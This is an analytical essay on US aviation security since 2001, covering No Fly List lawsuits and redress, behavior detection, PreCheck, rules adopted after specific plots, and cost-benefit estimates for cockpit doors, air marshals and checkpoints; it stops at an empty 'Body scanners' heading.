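In January 2005 police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford who was using a wheelchair, because she was on the No Fly List. She was allowed to fly home the next day, but the government later revoked her visa. She sued, and in 2014 a federal judge found that an FBI agent who meant to keep her off the list had filled in a form the wrong way round. The agent learned of his mistake only when lawyers questioned him in 2013, almost nine years after he made it.

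Better name matching would not have helped Ibrahim, because Secure Flight's predecessors had identified her correctly and the error was in her record. An audit by the Justice Department's inspector general had already found more than 50,000 watchlist records with no explanation of why they were there, according to the ACLU's *FBI Inspector General Reports 35 Percent Error Rate On Terror Watchlist*. Without an explanation, a reviewer cannot tell whether a record concerns an innocent person.

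Another lawsuit, *Latif v. Holder*, challenged the redress program. Thirteen Americans who could not board flights had applied for redress, but the government would not tell them whether they were on the list or why. In June 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that this violated their right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedures. The government changed the program in 2015. If an airline refuses to board American citizens or permanent residents and they apply for redress, the government now tells them whether they are on the list and may give them an unclassified summary of its reasons.

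Some of the plaintiffs argued that the revised system was still unfair and that its criteria were too vague. They lost in the Ninth Circuit in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), where the judges held that the criteria were not unconstitutionally vague merely because they required officials to predict future crimes. The ruling settled that legal question, but people on the list still have the practical difficulty of disproving a prediction about themselves.

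Yonas Fikre's case concerned what happens when the government takes someone off the list during a lawsuit. Fikre, an American citizen who had emigrated from Sudan, says that FBI agents told him on a visit there in 2009 that he could not fly home. By his account, they offered to help take him off the list if he informed on members of his mosque in Portland, Oregon. He refused. He also alleges that authorities in the United Arab Emirates later detained him for 106 days at the FBI's request.

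The government removed Fikre from the list in 2016 and asked the courts to dismiss his case, since he could now fly. It promised not to relist him based on "currently available information." The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), because the promise covered only what Fikre had already done and officials might list him again if he did something similar. The Court did not decide whether the original listing was lawful.

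The decision matters because Fikre's experience was not unusual. The ACLU identified 40 American citizens and residents who had challenged their listing in court, and said the government had kept some or all of its reasons secret in every case. It accused the government of repeatedly timing removals from the list to avoid a ruling. In August 2025 the Fourth Circuit relied on the Supreme Court's reasoning to revive a lawsuit by a former Air Force member who was no longer on the list, according to Law360's *Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al., Petitioners v. Yonas Fikre*.

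Outside court, GAO completed a restricted report on the watchlist in March 2025, whose title includes "Actions Needed to Improve Nomination and Redress for U.S. Persons," and later published a public version. But the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, another federal watchdog that had studied the watchlist, now has only one member. The administration removed the others in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

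Better redress serves security as well as civil liberties, because every mistaken entry takes up analysts' and airport officers' time. The Senate committee that counted the watchlist's 1.8 million names warned that officials might spend limited resources on low risks while "overlooking real threats."

### Watching for suspicious behavior

A watchlist cannot flag an attacker who has no record, so the TSA also trained officers to look for travelers who seemed nervous or deceptive. In principle, this would work against any attacker with any weapon. It depends on attackers behaving differently from people who are late, afraid of flying or arguing with their children, and on officers being able to see the difference.

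GAO reviewed more than 400 studies and found that people's ability to detect deception from behavior was "the same as or slightly better than chance" (quoted in Stewart and Mueller). It also found that after ten years the TSA could not show that its program reliably identified dangerous passengers.

Stewart and Mueller add that about 10 billion passengers had passed through American airports since 11 September, and that the officers had apparently found no terrorists planning to attack a flight. This is weaker evidence than the studies, because even excellent officers would have found nobody if hardly any attackers came through the airports where they worked.

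Attackers are so rare that even a very accurate officer would pick out mostly innocent people. Suppose one traveler in 100 million intends to attack a flight, and an officer notices 90% of attackers while wrongly suspecting 1% of everyone else. That officer would be far more accurate than the studies suggest is possible, yet he would still pick out about 1.1 million innocent people for every attacker he caught.

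For a time the TSA also used behavior detection officers to help choose which travelers not enrolled in PreCheck could use its quicker lanes, where they had less screening. The agency stopped using the officers for this in September 2015 and relied instead on trained dogs, which can detect explosives regardless of a traveler's state of mind.

### PreCheck and the people left in line

PreCheck is the reverse of a watchlist. The TSA vets volunteers who are probably not dangerous and screens them more lightly, so officers can spend more time on everybody else. PreCheck lanes can handle about twice as many people an hour as standard lanes, and Stewart and Mueller report that the program let the TSA employ over 1,500 fewer screeners, saving $110 million in fiscal year 2016.

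PreCheck's effect on security depends on which line an attacker joins. Stewart and Mueller estimate that it cuts the checkpoint's disruption rate by nearly 40% for low-risk passengers and raises it by almost 30% for high-risk ones. If those figures are exactly 40% and 30%, PreCheck improves the odds of catching an attacker when more than four in seven attackers go through the ordinary lanes (4/7 × 1.3 + 3/7 × 0.6 = 1). Stewart and Mueller estimate that the checkpoint's overall disruption rate rises from 25% without PreCheck to 30% when half of all passengers use it.

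Their estimate is plausible if background checks reject most would-be attackers or discourage them from applying. It would be too generous if an organization deliberately recruited people with clean records. A recruit could apply for membership and learn from the result whether the government trusted him before he took any risk at an airport.

### Interviews on El Al

El Al, Israel's national airline, is the usual example of security that focuses on people. Its security officers interview every passenger before the flight. In the summer of 2001 they found Richard Reid suspicious, so they searched everything he was carrying and wearing and seated an armed marshal next to him. He had no bomb on that trip. The French police who questioned him that December, by contrast, let him go.

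In 1986, officers at Heathrow questioned a pregnant Irish woman who was about to fly to Tel Aviv. The interview was inconclusive, so they searched her luggage and found a bomb in the lining of a bag that her Jordanian fiancé had given her. She did not know about the bomb, so she would have shown no guilty behavior for an officer to notice, and a watchlist could have helped only if it had led officers to her fiancé. Asking where a bag came from can expose a plot even when the passenger is telling the truth, provided someone then searches the bag.

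As of 2018, nobody had successfully attacked an El Al airliner for nearly fifty years, although the airline is an obvious target. The interviews do not alone explain this record, because El Al also puts marshals on every flight and fits its aircraft with double cockpit doors and missile defenses. Stewart and Mueller estimated the combined effect of the interviews and marshals on a bombing attempt. Assuming that the interviews would stop half of the attackers who reached them, they calculated that the overall chance of stopping an attack would rise from 93.1% to 96.6%. This would roughly halve an attacker's chance of success, but the assumption about interviews is a guess.

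The method is also very expensive. John Pistole, when he ran the TSA, estimated that Israel spent about ten times as much per passenger as the United States. Stewart and Mueller calculate that copying it would raise American spending on aviation security, public and private, from $10 billion a year to about $100 billion. Staffing would also be difficult. If each interview took five minutes, questioning 2.5 million travelers a day would fill about 26,000 eight-hour shifts, before allowing for breaks or quiet periods. The TSA has only about two and a half times that many employees, and most of them already have other duties.

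## How closely the rules followed the plots, and why they lasted

Bruce Schneier describes airport security since 2001 as screeners and attackers reacting to each other. "This is a stupid game, and we should stop playing it," Schneier (2012) wrote in *Economist Debates*, in a debate with Kip Hawley. In his account, screeners looked for guns and bombs, so the hijackers used blades. Screeners then took the blades, so the next attacker hid a bomb in his shoes, and the pattern continued with liquids, underwear and printer cartridges.

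The dates support only part of this story. The delay in the table below starts at the attack, or at the arrests if police stopped the plot first. "None known" means only that no later attempt has become public.

| Method | Plot | American rule | Delay | Known before? | Tried again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small knives | Hijackings, 11 Sept. 2001 | Cabin ban, Sept. 2001 | Days | Yes; a proposed ban failed in 1993 | No similar hijacking known |
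| Forcing the cockpit door | Hijackings, 11 Sept. 2001 | Hardened doors: standard Jan. 2002, deadline Apr. 2003 | 4 months to the standard | Yes; international standards date from 1997 | Yes, by lone attackers, who failed |
| Lighting a bomb by hand | Shoe bomb, 22 Dec. 2001 | Lighter ban, Apr. 2005 | 3 years 4 months | Unclear | Not with a lighter, as far as is known |
| Bomb in shoes | Shoe bomb, 22 Dec. 2001 | Shoes off for nearly everyone, Aug. 2006 | Over 4½ years | Unclear | None known |
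| Liquid explosives | Arrests, 10 Aug. 2006 | Total ban, Aug. 2006; 3-ounce limit, Sept. 2006 | Same day | Yes, since 1994, though Hawley called this formula new | 2006 was itself a repeat; none known since against American flights |
| Bomb under clothing | Flight 253, 25 Dec. 2009 | Larger body scanner program, Mar. 2010 | About 3 months | Yes; scanner trials began in 2007 | Yes; agencies found an improved bomb in 2012 |
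| Bomb in a printer cartridge | Cargo bombs, 29 Oct. 2010 | Ban on large cartridges, Nov. 2010 | 10 days | Bombs in freight, yes | None known |
| Bomb in an electronic device | No public plot | Switch-on checks abroad, July 2014 | None to measure | Yes, since at least 1988 | Yes, in Somalia in 2016 |
| Bomb in a laptop | Daallo Airlines, 2 Feb. 2016 | Cabin ban on flights from ten airports, Mar. 2017 | 13 months | Yes | None known |
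| Explosive powder | Sydney plot, July 2017 | Extra checks abroad, June 2018 | 11 months | Yes | None known |

Half of these rules came within about four months of a plot. In at least eight of the ten rows, officials already knew about the general method but introduced the rule only after someone tried it, or tried it again.

### Phones, laptops and powders

In July 2014 the TSA told some foreign airports with direct flights to the United States to have travelers switch on their phones and laptops. A device that would not start could not go on the plane, because someone might have emptied it to make room for a bomb. Officials were acting on intelligence that bomb makers in Yemen and Syria were working together. Hiding bombs in electronics was an old idea. A bomb inside a radio-cassette player destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988.

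On 2 February 2016 a bomb, apparently in a laptop, blew a hole in a Daallo Airlines plane that had just left Mogadishu. The explosion killed the bomber, and the pilots landed safely. More than a year later, on 21 March 2017, the United States banned devices larger than a phone from the cabin on direct flights from ten airports in the Middle East, North Africa and Turkey. Officials cited the Somali bombing and newer intelligence among their reasons. Passengers could still pack a laptop in a checked bag, where a bomb could also explode and a battery fire would be harder to put out.

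The laptop ban lasted only four months. The Department of Homeland Security offered to lift it for airports and airlines that adopted stricter screening, and did so as each one complied.

The rule on powders is milder. In July 2017 Australian police broke up a plot to bomb an Etihad flight from Sydney. From the end of June 2018, the TSA asked foreign airports to examine containers of more than 12 ounces of powder in carry-on bags on flights to the United States. Travelers could keep the powder if officers cleared it.

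### Where the pattern fails

The plots and rules did not strictly alternate. Schneier wrote in the 2012 debate, "We screened footwear, so they tried to use liquids," but the general rule on shoes followed the liquid plot. The lighter ban also came after a delay of more than three years.

Body scanners do not fit well either, because the program predates Flight 253. In October 2008 Hawley wrote on the TSA blog that the agency was buying more than 100 scanners. He was answering an article in *The Atlantic* about items travelers could hide on their bodies.

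Whether a plot threatened the United States seems to have influenced the rules about objects more than whether its method worked. The two deadliest bombings of airliners since 2001 both hit Russian planes. Chechen bombers destroyed two aircraft in August 2004, killing about 90 people, and a bomb brought down a Metrojet flight over Sinai in October 2015, killing 224. The TSA ordered more pat-downs after the first attack and tighter screening at some foreign airports after the second, but neither attack led to new banned items for American travelers. The best-known rules about objects came from the shoe bomb, which failed, and the liquid plot, which police stopped, both aimed at flights to the United States.

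### Why officials copy the last plot

People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. The bomb on Flight 253 to Detroit is easier to recall than the millions of flights without one. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy*, describe a television discussion three days after that flight. The presenter, Gwen Ifill, mentioned that American airliners had suffered one terrorist incident for every 16.5 million flights over the previous decade, but neither she nor the three terrorism experts on the program mentioned the figure again.

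Fear of blame also gives officials a reason to guard against methods that have already been used. In *Interview with Kip Hawley* (2007), Schneier told Hawley that screening shoes was "cover your ass" security. He argued that the public would condemn the TSA if another shoe bomb got through, but would more easily forgive it for missing a method few people had heard of. Hawley called this "dead wrong" and said blame was nothing compared with what he and his colleagues would feel if they failed to prevent an attack. He may well have been sincere, but guilt creates much the same incentive as blame, because an official would also find it harder to forgive himself for letting the same method work twice.

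A ban is also quick to impose. The TSA banned liquids on the day the arrests became public, while intelligence agencies spent well over a year clearing the watchlist backlog that followed Flight 253. Travelers notice a ban at once, but hardly any would notice a better search of the State Department's visa records.

Mueller and Stewart doubt that public pressure excuses all this. Voters may demand that the government "do something," but they do not specify that it should make people take off their shoes. Britain may face a greater domestic threat than America does, yet it spends proportionately less than half as much on homeland security, and its politicians do not seem to suffer for it. Public pressure can therefore explain much less about a government's choice of a particular rule than about its decision to respond.

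### The lighter ban

Ending a security rule is politically riskier than keeping it. Mueller and Stewart quote the journalist James Fallows, who observed that a politician who backs more security "can never be proven 'wrong.'" If no attack follows, he can say the measures worked, and if one does, he can say the country needs more of them. A politician who wants less security can never be proved right and will be blamed for any later attack.

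The lighter ban shows how hard it can be to remove a rule that almost nobody defends. Lawmakers reasoned that Reid might have succeeded with a lighter instead of matches, according to a *New York Times* article that Boing Boing (2007) quoted. In December 2004 Congress ordered the TSA to ban butane lighters, and the agency extended the ban to all lighters because officers would struggle to tell the types apart. Passengers could still carry a book of matches.

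Officers took more than 11.6 million lighters in 2006, about seven for every knife or blade, according to The Moodie Davitt Report's *Cleared for takeoff* (2007). Throwing them away cost $4.3 million that year. The TSA estimated that a bag search took three minutes on average, so searching a bag for every lighter would have taken about 580,000 hours. The true figure was lower because many travelers handed their lighters over without a search, but the agency did not record how many did.

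Hawley could not end the ban by himself. Years later he called lighters "untouchable" because an act of Congress had banned them. In October 2006 Congress let the TSA stop enforcing the ban if its chief decided that lighters were not a significant threat, and he made that decision the next summer. TSA's *Prohibited Items; New Enforcement Policy Regarding Lighters* (2007) announced only that the agency would "no longer enforce the prohibition." The law stayed in place, so no member of Congress had to vote to let lighters back on planes.

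GAO's *Transportation Security Administration's Suspension of the Butane Lighter Ban Onboard Commercial Aircraft* (2008) examined the following year. Nobody had used a lighter to set off a bomb, but disruptive passengers had used lighters in seven incidents. Nine of the twelve aviation groups and experts GAO interviewed supported the suspension.

The TSA also told Congress that officers had become better at finding bombs because they no longer had to look for lighters. GAO could not confirm this, because the TSA had introduced new training, drills and equipment at about the same time and had not counted bag searches before or after the change. Only three of ten airport security directors thought searches had declined. The case for dropping the ban therefore rests on how little protection it gave, since nobody has shown that dropping it improved the rest of the screening.

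### Small knives, 2013

Hawley wrote in a 2012 *Wall Street Journal* essay, which Schneier quotes at length in *Hawley Channels His Inner Schneier*, that officials had considered knives "too emotionally charged for the American public" to allow back. His successor, John Pistole, still tried to allow small ones. In March 2013 he announced that from 25 April travelers could carry folding knives with blades of up to 2.36 inches (6 cm), along with hockey sticks, golf clubs and some other sports equipment. He wanted officers to concentrate on bombs and American rules to match international ones.

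Unions representing about 90,000 flight attendants campaigned against the plan, and air marshals, some airlines and many members of Congress joined them. The TSA postponed the change on 22 April, a week after the Boston Marathon bombing, and dropped it on 5 June.

The TSA had already relaxed a ban in 2005, when it allowed scissors and small tools. A spokesperson for the Association of Flight Attendants had predicted "blood running in the aisles," which Schneier cites as an example of irrational fear, but the public accepted the change. The scissors could have longer blades than the knives the agency gave up on allowing eight years later, so blade length cannot explain the different outcomes. The reason may be that people don't associate scissors with 11 September.

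The flight attendants had a reasonable argument. Hawley thought the TSA should prevent catastrophes and did not have to protect every passenger from harm. But the hardened cockpit door does not protect flight attendants, who work outside it. The disagreement over the plan was often about whether the checkpoint exists to protect the aircraft or everyone on it.

### The rules that did go

Schneier concluded that relaxing a rule is "all political risk, and no political gain." He made much the same point in July 2025, when he told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution for *The shoes finally come off TSA's 'security theater'* (2025) that officials rarely end such a rule "even if it makes no sense." Yet Kristi Noem had just ended the shoe rule, with the obvious gain of shorter lines in mind. She did take a political risk, as a senator was demanding the rule's return within nine months.

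Mueller and Stewart list a dozen or so times when relaxing a security rule caused little trouble. Airlines stopped asking travelers whether they had packed their own bags. Passengers flying into Washington's Reagan National Airport no longer had to stay seated for the last half hour. In September 2026 the TSA began letting vetted people without tickets walk to the gate at 13 airports (Elliott, 2026, *Have we forgotten the lessons of 9/11?*). Politicians may therefore overestimate the danger of relaxing a rule. Rules seem harder to relax when they cover objects that people connect with a particular attack, especially when an organized group will protest.

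Some rules also last because nobody has to renew them. The liquid limit never had an end date. In September 2007 Hawley expected it to stay at least until the end of that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Security hassles will lessen -- someday*, and it has lasted twenty years. The laptop ban, by contrast, gave airlines a strong commercial reason to meet its conditions quickly.

### The value of reassurance

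In January 2007 Schneier noticed that a hospital had put electronic tags on infants' ankles to prevent abduction. By his figures, kidnappers took about one newborn in 375,000. He thought the tags were worthwhile anyway because they were cheap and let parents relax when staff took a baby away for tests. For the same reasons, he concluded that posting the National Guard troops in airports with unloaded guns was "probably the right thing to do."

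Security theater can do more than comfort people. Glaskowsky (2008), in *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, notes that frightened people make bad decisions, such as refusing to fly when the alternatives are more dangerous. Clark Kent Ervin, a former inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, objected to Schneier's habit of comparing the odds of dying in an attack with other risks, because attacks also do great psychological and economic damage (*Everything We Know About Security Is Wrong*). If he is right, calming people has some value apart from preventing attacks.

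But security measures reassure only people who believe they work. Schneier called the lighter ban "bad theater," since anyone could see that matches were still allowed. By 2012 he was arguing that checkpoint rules made people more afraid by reminding them of terrorists every time they flew. An audience member at the talk Glaskowsky attended raised the opposite problem, that people who feel safe may not notice when the danger grows.

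Fear also fades, so reassurance is a poor argument for a shoe rule that began more than four years after the shoe bomb and lasted nineteen years. It is a good argument for the troops, who were in airports within weeks of the attacks, when many Americans were afraid to fly, and who left in 2002.

### Hawley's case for closing a known method

Hawley told Schneier in 2007 that he was in "vehement agreement" that security should not focus on one object at a time. But he thought the TSA had a duty to block "known continued active attack methods like shoes and liquids." When someone has already tried a method, a design for it exists, and perhaps people who know how to use it, so another group can easily copy it if the government doesn't block it. Hawley added on the TSA blog that bomb makers are usually clever but the people who carry the bombs may not be, so "even if 'all' we do is stop dumb terrorists,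 we are reducing risk."

The table partly supports him, since attackers did return to liquids and underwear bombs. Hawley found the second underwear bomb puzzling. In *What Kip Hawley Doesn't Understand About Terrorism*, Shostack recalls hearing him say on the radio that he did not understand why al-Qaeda kept trying underwear bombs. One answer, from Hawley's own 2007 argument, is that the group already had the design and only needed to improve it.

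Schneier's best reply was to ask how the TSA decided which methods were active. He cited the Russian bombings of 2004, which used a method that had worked but that the TSA was not treating the same way. Hawley did not address the bombings. If imitation were the main worry, a method that had destroyed two airliners should have ranked above one that had failed. Hawley could fairly have answered that the methods deserved different treatment because al-Qaeda was attacking American planes and Chechen groups were not. But a rule that depends on one group's plans should end when the group gives them up or can no longer carry them out, and the TSA never told the public what evidence would have persuaded it that shoe bombs were no longer a threat.

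## What the measures cost for each life saved

A rule aimed at the last plot could still be worth having if it saved enough lives for the money. To compare money with lives, economists ask what people will pay to be slightly safer. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $65 to reduce their chance of dying this year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $6.5 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, though it reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk and not what anyone would accept in exchange for their life.

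A report for the Department of Homeland Security recommended valuing each life saved at $6.5 million in 2010 dollars, according to *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners* (Stewart and Mueller, 2011). In their 2008 study of aviation security, Stewart and Mueller used a range of $1 million to $10 million, which they considered typical of federal agencies. They compared this range with each measure's cost per life saved, which is its yearly cost divided by the number of deaths it should prevent in a year. If a measure's cost per life saved is far above the range, the same money would probably save more people elsewhere.

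Governments often ignore the range. Among the regulations Stewart and Mueller list, seat belts and air bags cost about $100,000 per life saved, and a 1989 ban on asbestos cost $131.8 million, both in 1995 dollars. In 2007 dollars, the asbestos figure is about $182 million, almost exactly their figure for air marshals.

### Cockpit doors and air marshals

The 2008 calculation concerns a repeat of 11 September. Its formula is:

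cost per life saved = yearly cost ÷ (yearly deaths without the measure × share of the risk it removes)

Stewart and Mueller assumed that without better security such an attack would happen once every ten years, killing about 300 people a year on average. They also assumed that all the security measures before boarding would together stop half of all attempts. They divided the other half equally among the hardened door, the passengers and crew, and the marshals, giving each 16.67%. But marshals might be on only one flight in ten, so they reduced the marshals' share to 1.67%.

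Each door cost $30,000 to $50,000 to buy and install, and its weight made the aircraft burn more fuel. Stewart and Mueller put the total for all airlines at about $40 million a year. Marshals cost about $900 million, including some $195 million that airlines said they lost by giving them free seats. The results are:

- Doors: $40 million ÷ (300 × 16.67%) = $40 million ÷ 50 lives = $0.8 million per life
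- Marshals: $900 million ÷ (300 × 1.67%) = $900 million ÷ 5 lives = $180 million per life

Since the shares are guesses, Stewart and Mueller tried others.

| Assumption | Doors, per life saved | Marshals, per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | $0.8 million | $180 million |
| Security before boarding stops 80% of attempts | $2 million | $450 million |
| Passengers and crew do not resist | $0.53 million | $120 million |
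| Security before boarding stops nothing | $0.4 million | $90 million |

The cockpit doors pass every test, while the air marshals fail them all. Marshals on one flight in ten would cost $30 million per life saved, even if they always worked when aboard and no other measure worked. To bring that down to $10 million, they would have to be on at least 30% of flights.

These tests vary how well the measures work, but not how often hijackers would attack. If each attack kills about 3,000 people, the doors cost less than $10 million per life saved as long as an attack would otherwise happen at least once in 125 years. Marshals would meet that threshold only if there would otherwise be almost two such attacks a year. The case for the doors therefore holds even if attacks like 11 September are very rare.

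Stewart and Mueller argue that the money spent on marshals could save more lives elsewhere, for example through smoke alarms, at $200,000 per life. That figure seems to be a slip, because the study they quote gives it as the cost of each *year* of life saved. At that rate, saving someone with 40 years left would cost $8 million, which is still far less than the $180 million per life for marshals.

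A count of deaths also leaves out the economic damage. In their 2013 study, Stewart and Mueller put the total loss from the 2001 attacks at up to $200 billion, including about $20 billion for the deaths. If an attack on that scale happened once a decade, the 2008 shares would imply that the marshals produce about $330 million in benefits a year at a cost of $900 million. The benefits of the doors would be more than 80 times their cost.

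The 2013 study avoided guessing how often attacks happen. It asked instead how many otherwise successful attacks a year would make a measure break even, if each attack cost $50 billion:

break-even attacks per year = yearly cost ÷ (risk reduction × loss per attack)

The secondary barrier, the gate that protects an open cockpit door, would cost $13.5 million a year across the American fleet and cut the risk by about 5 percentage points. It would pay for itself if there were one attack every 200 years. Armed pilots, at $22 million a year, would pay for themselves at about one attack every 45 years. Marshals, who by then cost $1.2 billion a year, would need 2.4 attacks a year. Stewart and Mueller reached that figure by rounding their best estimate of the marshals' contribution up from 0.6 points to 1. Without the rounding, marshals would need four attacks a year.

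The same study describes a cheaper combination that puts barriers on every aircraft, doubles the number of armed pilots and cuts the marshals' budget to a quarter. Keeping the full marshal service would cost another $900 million a year and reduce the risk by only 0.1 points more.

### A bomb carried by a passenger

In their 2018 model of a bomb carried by a passenger, Stewart and Mueller assumed that the attacker belonged to a terrorist organization and had not been deterred. They multiplied his chances of getting past each of 18 layers, which form four groups:

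- The twelve layers before boarding, from intelligence to bomb specialists, let 30.5% of attackers through.
- The passengers, crew, marshals and other officers on board fail to stop 69.8% of those who get that far.
- The bomb works 65% of the time.
- A working bomb destroys the aircraft 50% of the time.

The attacker's chance of success is therefore 0.305 × 0.698 × 0.65 × 0.5, or 6.9%, so the attack has a 93.1% chance of failing. More than half of that protection would remain without any security, because a bomb that nobody tried to stop would destroy the aircraft only about a third of the time (0.65 × 0.5).

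Stewart and Mueller estimated what each layer adds by removing it and recalculating the attacker's chance of success. Checkpoint officers have a disruption rate of 30%, and document checkers have a rate of 5%. Without both, the attacker's chance rises from 6.9% to 10.4% (0.069 ÷ (0.70 × 0.95)), so the two layers together reduce the risk by 3.5 percentage points.

The benefit-to-cost ratio also needs an attack rate, a loss and a cost. Stewart and Mueller counted two attempts in the sixteen years from 2002 to 2017 and rounded the rate up to 0.15 a year. They took $25 billion as the average loss, including the economic disruption. The checkpoint costs $3.5 billion a year, but they assigned half of that to hijackings and half of the rest to deterring bombers, leaving about $900 million for stopping those who try. The ratio is:

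0.15 attacks a year × 3.5% × $25 billion ÷ $900 million ≈ 0.15

Each dollar thus buys about 15 cents of protection. The table gives the same calculation for other layers.

| Layer | Risk reduction (points) | Yearly cost of stopping bombers | Benefit-to-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers and crew | 2.8 | $0.75 million | 140 |
| Police and FBI | 2.3 | $125 million | 0.69 |
| Patrol teams | 0.37 | $20 million | 0.69 |
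| Dogs | 0.37 | $32 million | 0.44 |
| No-fly list and passenger prescreening | 0.37 | $45 million | 0.31 |
| Checkpoint and document check | 3.5 | $900 million | 0.15 |
| Intelligence | 1.2 | $362.5 million | 0.12 |
| Behavior detection | 0.07 | $50 million | 0.05 |
| Air marshals | 0.07 | $105.5 million | 0.02 |

Of the measures in the table, only passengers and crew provide benefits that exceed their costs. PreCheck, which the table omits, does too, because it saves money while slightly improving security. Stewart and Mueller still call the police, patrol teams and dogs acceptable under a looser standard borrowed from British safety regulation. That standard allows costs of up to three times the benefits, but the no-fly list still narrowly fails it, and the checkpoint clearly does.

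The table only partly supports Bruce Schneier's preference for investigation and intelligence. Police work does much better than the checkpoint, but intelligence does slightly worse. The calculation may undervalue intelligence because it leaves out foiled plots against other targets. The figure for marshals is also incomplete because stopping bombs is not their main job, although they failed the test against hijackers as well.

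The checkpoint would break even at about one undeterred attack a year. Its 3.5-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth $875 million per attack (3.5% of $25 billion), nearly the $900 million it costs each year. Attacks on that scale have been far less frequent since 2001.

If each successful bombing killed 300 people, the same figures imply that the checkpoint would save about 1.6 lives a year (0.15 × 3.5% × 300), at roughly $570 million each. This looks far worse than a benefit-to-cost ratio of 0.15 because it leaves out the economic damage. At $6.5 million per life, 300 deaths account for only about $2 billion of the $25 billion loss, so most of the checkpoint's benefit in the model comes from avoiding disruption.

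Cheaper screening would help, but perhaps less than Stewart and Mueller suggest. They cite a House committee's finding that private screeners were 42% cheaper, and say that such a saving would bring the benefit-to-cost ratio close to 0.4. But cutting costs by 42% would raise the ratio from 0.15 to only about 0.26, which is below their own standard for an acceptable cost.

### How far to trust the model

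Stewart and Mueller set the disruption rates by converting phrases into percentages, such as 25% for "probably not" and 5% for "almost certainly not." A former chief risk officer of the TSA put the checkpoint's rate at 75–85%, while the covert tests of 2015 suggest a rate closer to 5%. At 80%, the checkpoint would reduce the risk by about 8.4 percentage points and have a benefit-to-cost ratio of 0.35. At 5%, the ratio would be about 0.04. If the attack rate and loss are right, the checkpoint therefore fails to cover its costs even by the former TSA official's estimate.

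Those two numbers are also uncertain. Neither the shoe bomber nor the underwear bomber boarded in the United States, and the last suspected attempt to bring a bomb into an airliner cabin there was in 1985. A rate of one attempt every 30 years would lower the checkpoint's ratio to 0.03. A loss of $50 billion, Stewart and Mueller's upper limit, would double the ratio to 0.29. They also mention a RAND study that put the loss from an airliner shot down by a missile at more than $15 billion. At $15 billion, the ratio would be 0.09.

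Stewart and Mueller call their results "very robust" because large changes in the disruption rates usually move the overall figure by no more than four points. But that figure is so close to 100% that losing the checkpoint's 3.5 points would raise an attacker's chance of success by half. Across all their tests, the attacker's chance of success varies more than fivefold, from 2.7% to 14.4%.

The multiplication also treats the layers as independent, which probably undervalues the checkpoint. As Stewart and Mueller acknowledge, a bomb small enough to escape detection is hard to build and may not destroy the aircraft. Having to get past the checkpoint is therefore one reason bombs fail, but the model counts those failures under separate layers. If removing the checkpoint let attackers use simpler bombs that failed half as often, the checkpoint would be worth about 6.3 points and its ratio would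 rise to 0.26.

Stewart and Mueller write that the overall risk is essentially the same whether or not passengers remove their shoes, but they assumed this and did not calculate it. Their model gives the checkpoint the same chance of disrupting an attack wherever the bomb is hidden. If some scanners cannot examine shoes, as the inspector general's 2025 tests reportedly found, the chance of disrupting a shoe bombing at those checkpoints could be close to zero. The attacker's chance of success would then be 9.9% instead of 6.9%.

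### Attacks that nobody attempts

The largest omission is deterrence. Stewart and Mueller estimate that counting it for every layer would raise the overall risk reduction from 93.1% to more than 98%. But the checkpoint's ratio covers only attempted attacks, and it excludes both the benefits of deterrence and its cost, which is half of the checkpoint's budget against bombers.

Without the checkpoint, each attempt would have a 10.4% chance of causing a $25 billion loss, or an average loss of $2.6 billion. The checkpoint's budget for deterring and detecting bombers is $1.75 billion a year. By this rough calculation, it would pay for itself if removing it raised attempts from 0.15 a year to about 0.77, or roughly three more every five years. Nobody knows whether that would happen. Some of the people it deters might also attack something other than an airliner, which would reduce the benefit.

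The mathematician Susan Martonosi and Arnold Barnett, an aviation safety specialist at MIT, treat deterrence as central. In *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* (2006), they guessed that ordinary screening would catch 20% of attackers and the more thorough secondary screening 50%. If officials chose half of all attackers for secondary screening, the overall rate would be 35%. Stewart and Mueller cite Martonosi and Barnett for a rate of about 50%, but that was the pair's guess for secondary screening alone. The overall figure of 35% is close to Stewart and Mueller's own 30%.

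Martonosi and Barnett then assumed that each terrorist group has a minimum acceptable chance of success, equally likely to be anywhere between 25% and 75%, and doesn't attack if its chance is lower. When screening stops 35% of attempts, a group has a 65% chance of success, which deters one group in five. The overall chance of a successful attack is then 52% (0.8 × 0.65). If screening stops 40% of attempts, it deters three groups in ten and the overall chance falls to 42% (0.7 × 0.6), which is twice the drop there would be without deterrence.

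They describe these inputs as "mildly educated" guesses, and the doubling depends on attackers thinking only about the checkpoint. A group that knew about the other layers and believed Stewart and Mueller's numbers would expect to succeed about 7% of the time with the checkpoint and 10% without it. Both figures are well below 25%, so the other layers alone would deter every group in the example. The checkpoint deters most if attackers overestimate it or know little about the rest of the system. That is plausible, since travelers can see the checkpoint but can't see measures such as wiretaps.

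Barnett thinks heavy spending on aviation security is reasonable. In his lecture slides, *The Cost of Aviation Security*, he points out that even before 2001, terrorists had killed more American civilians during air journeys than during any other activity. According to Martonosi and Barnett (2004), in *Some Issues in Airline Security*, terrorists killed 724 American civilians worldwide from 1968 until the 2001 attacks. Attacks on aviation accounted for 38% of those deaths, although people spend only about 0.1% of their time on air travel. The terrorism risk in an hour of air travel was therefore more than 600 times the risk in an hour of anything else.

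The comparison is a good reason to give aviation priority over other targets, but it does not show how much to spend, because a risk can be 600 times as large as another and still be very small. Thirty-eight percent of 724 is about 275 deaths, or eight a year, compared with the 300 a year in Stewart and Mueller's 2008 calculation.

Barnett calculated that keeping heavier mail off passenger planes would break even if it prevented one disaster in 20 years. The ban cost airlines $250 million a year in revenue, while a terrorist attack that destroyed a plane might cost the industry $5 billion. He asked whether officials had done any better analysis before deciding to lift the ban.

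### Body scanners

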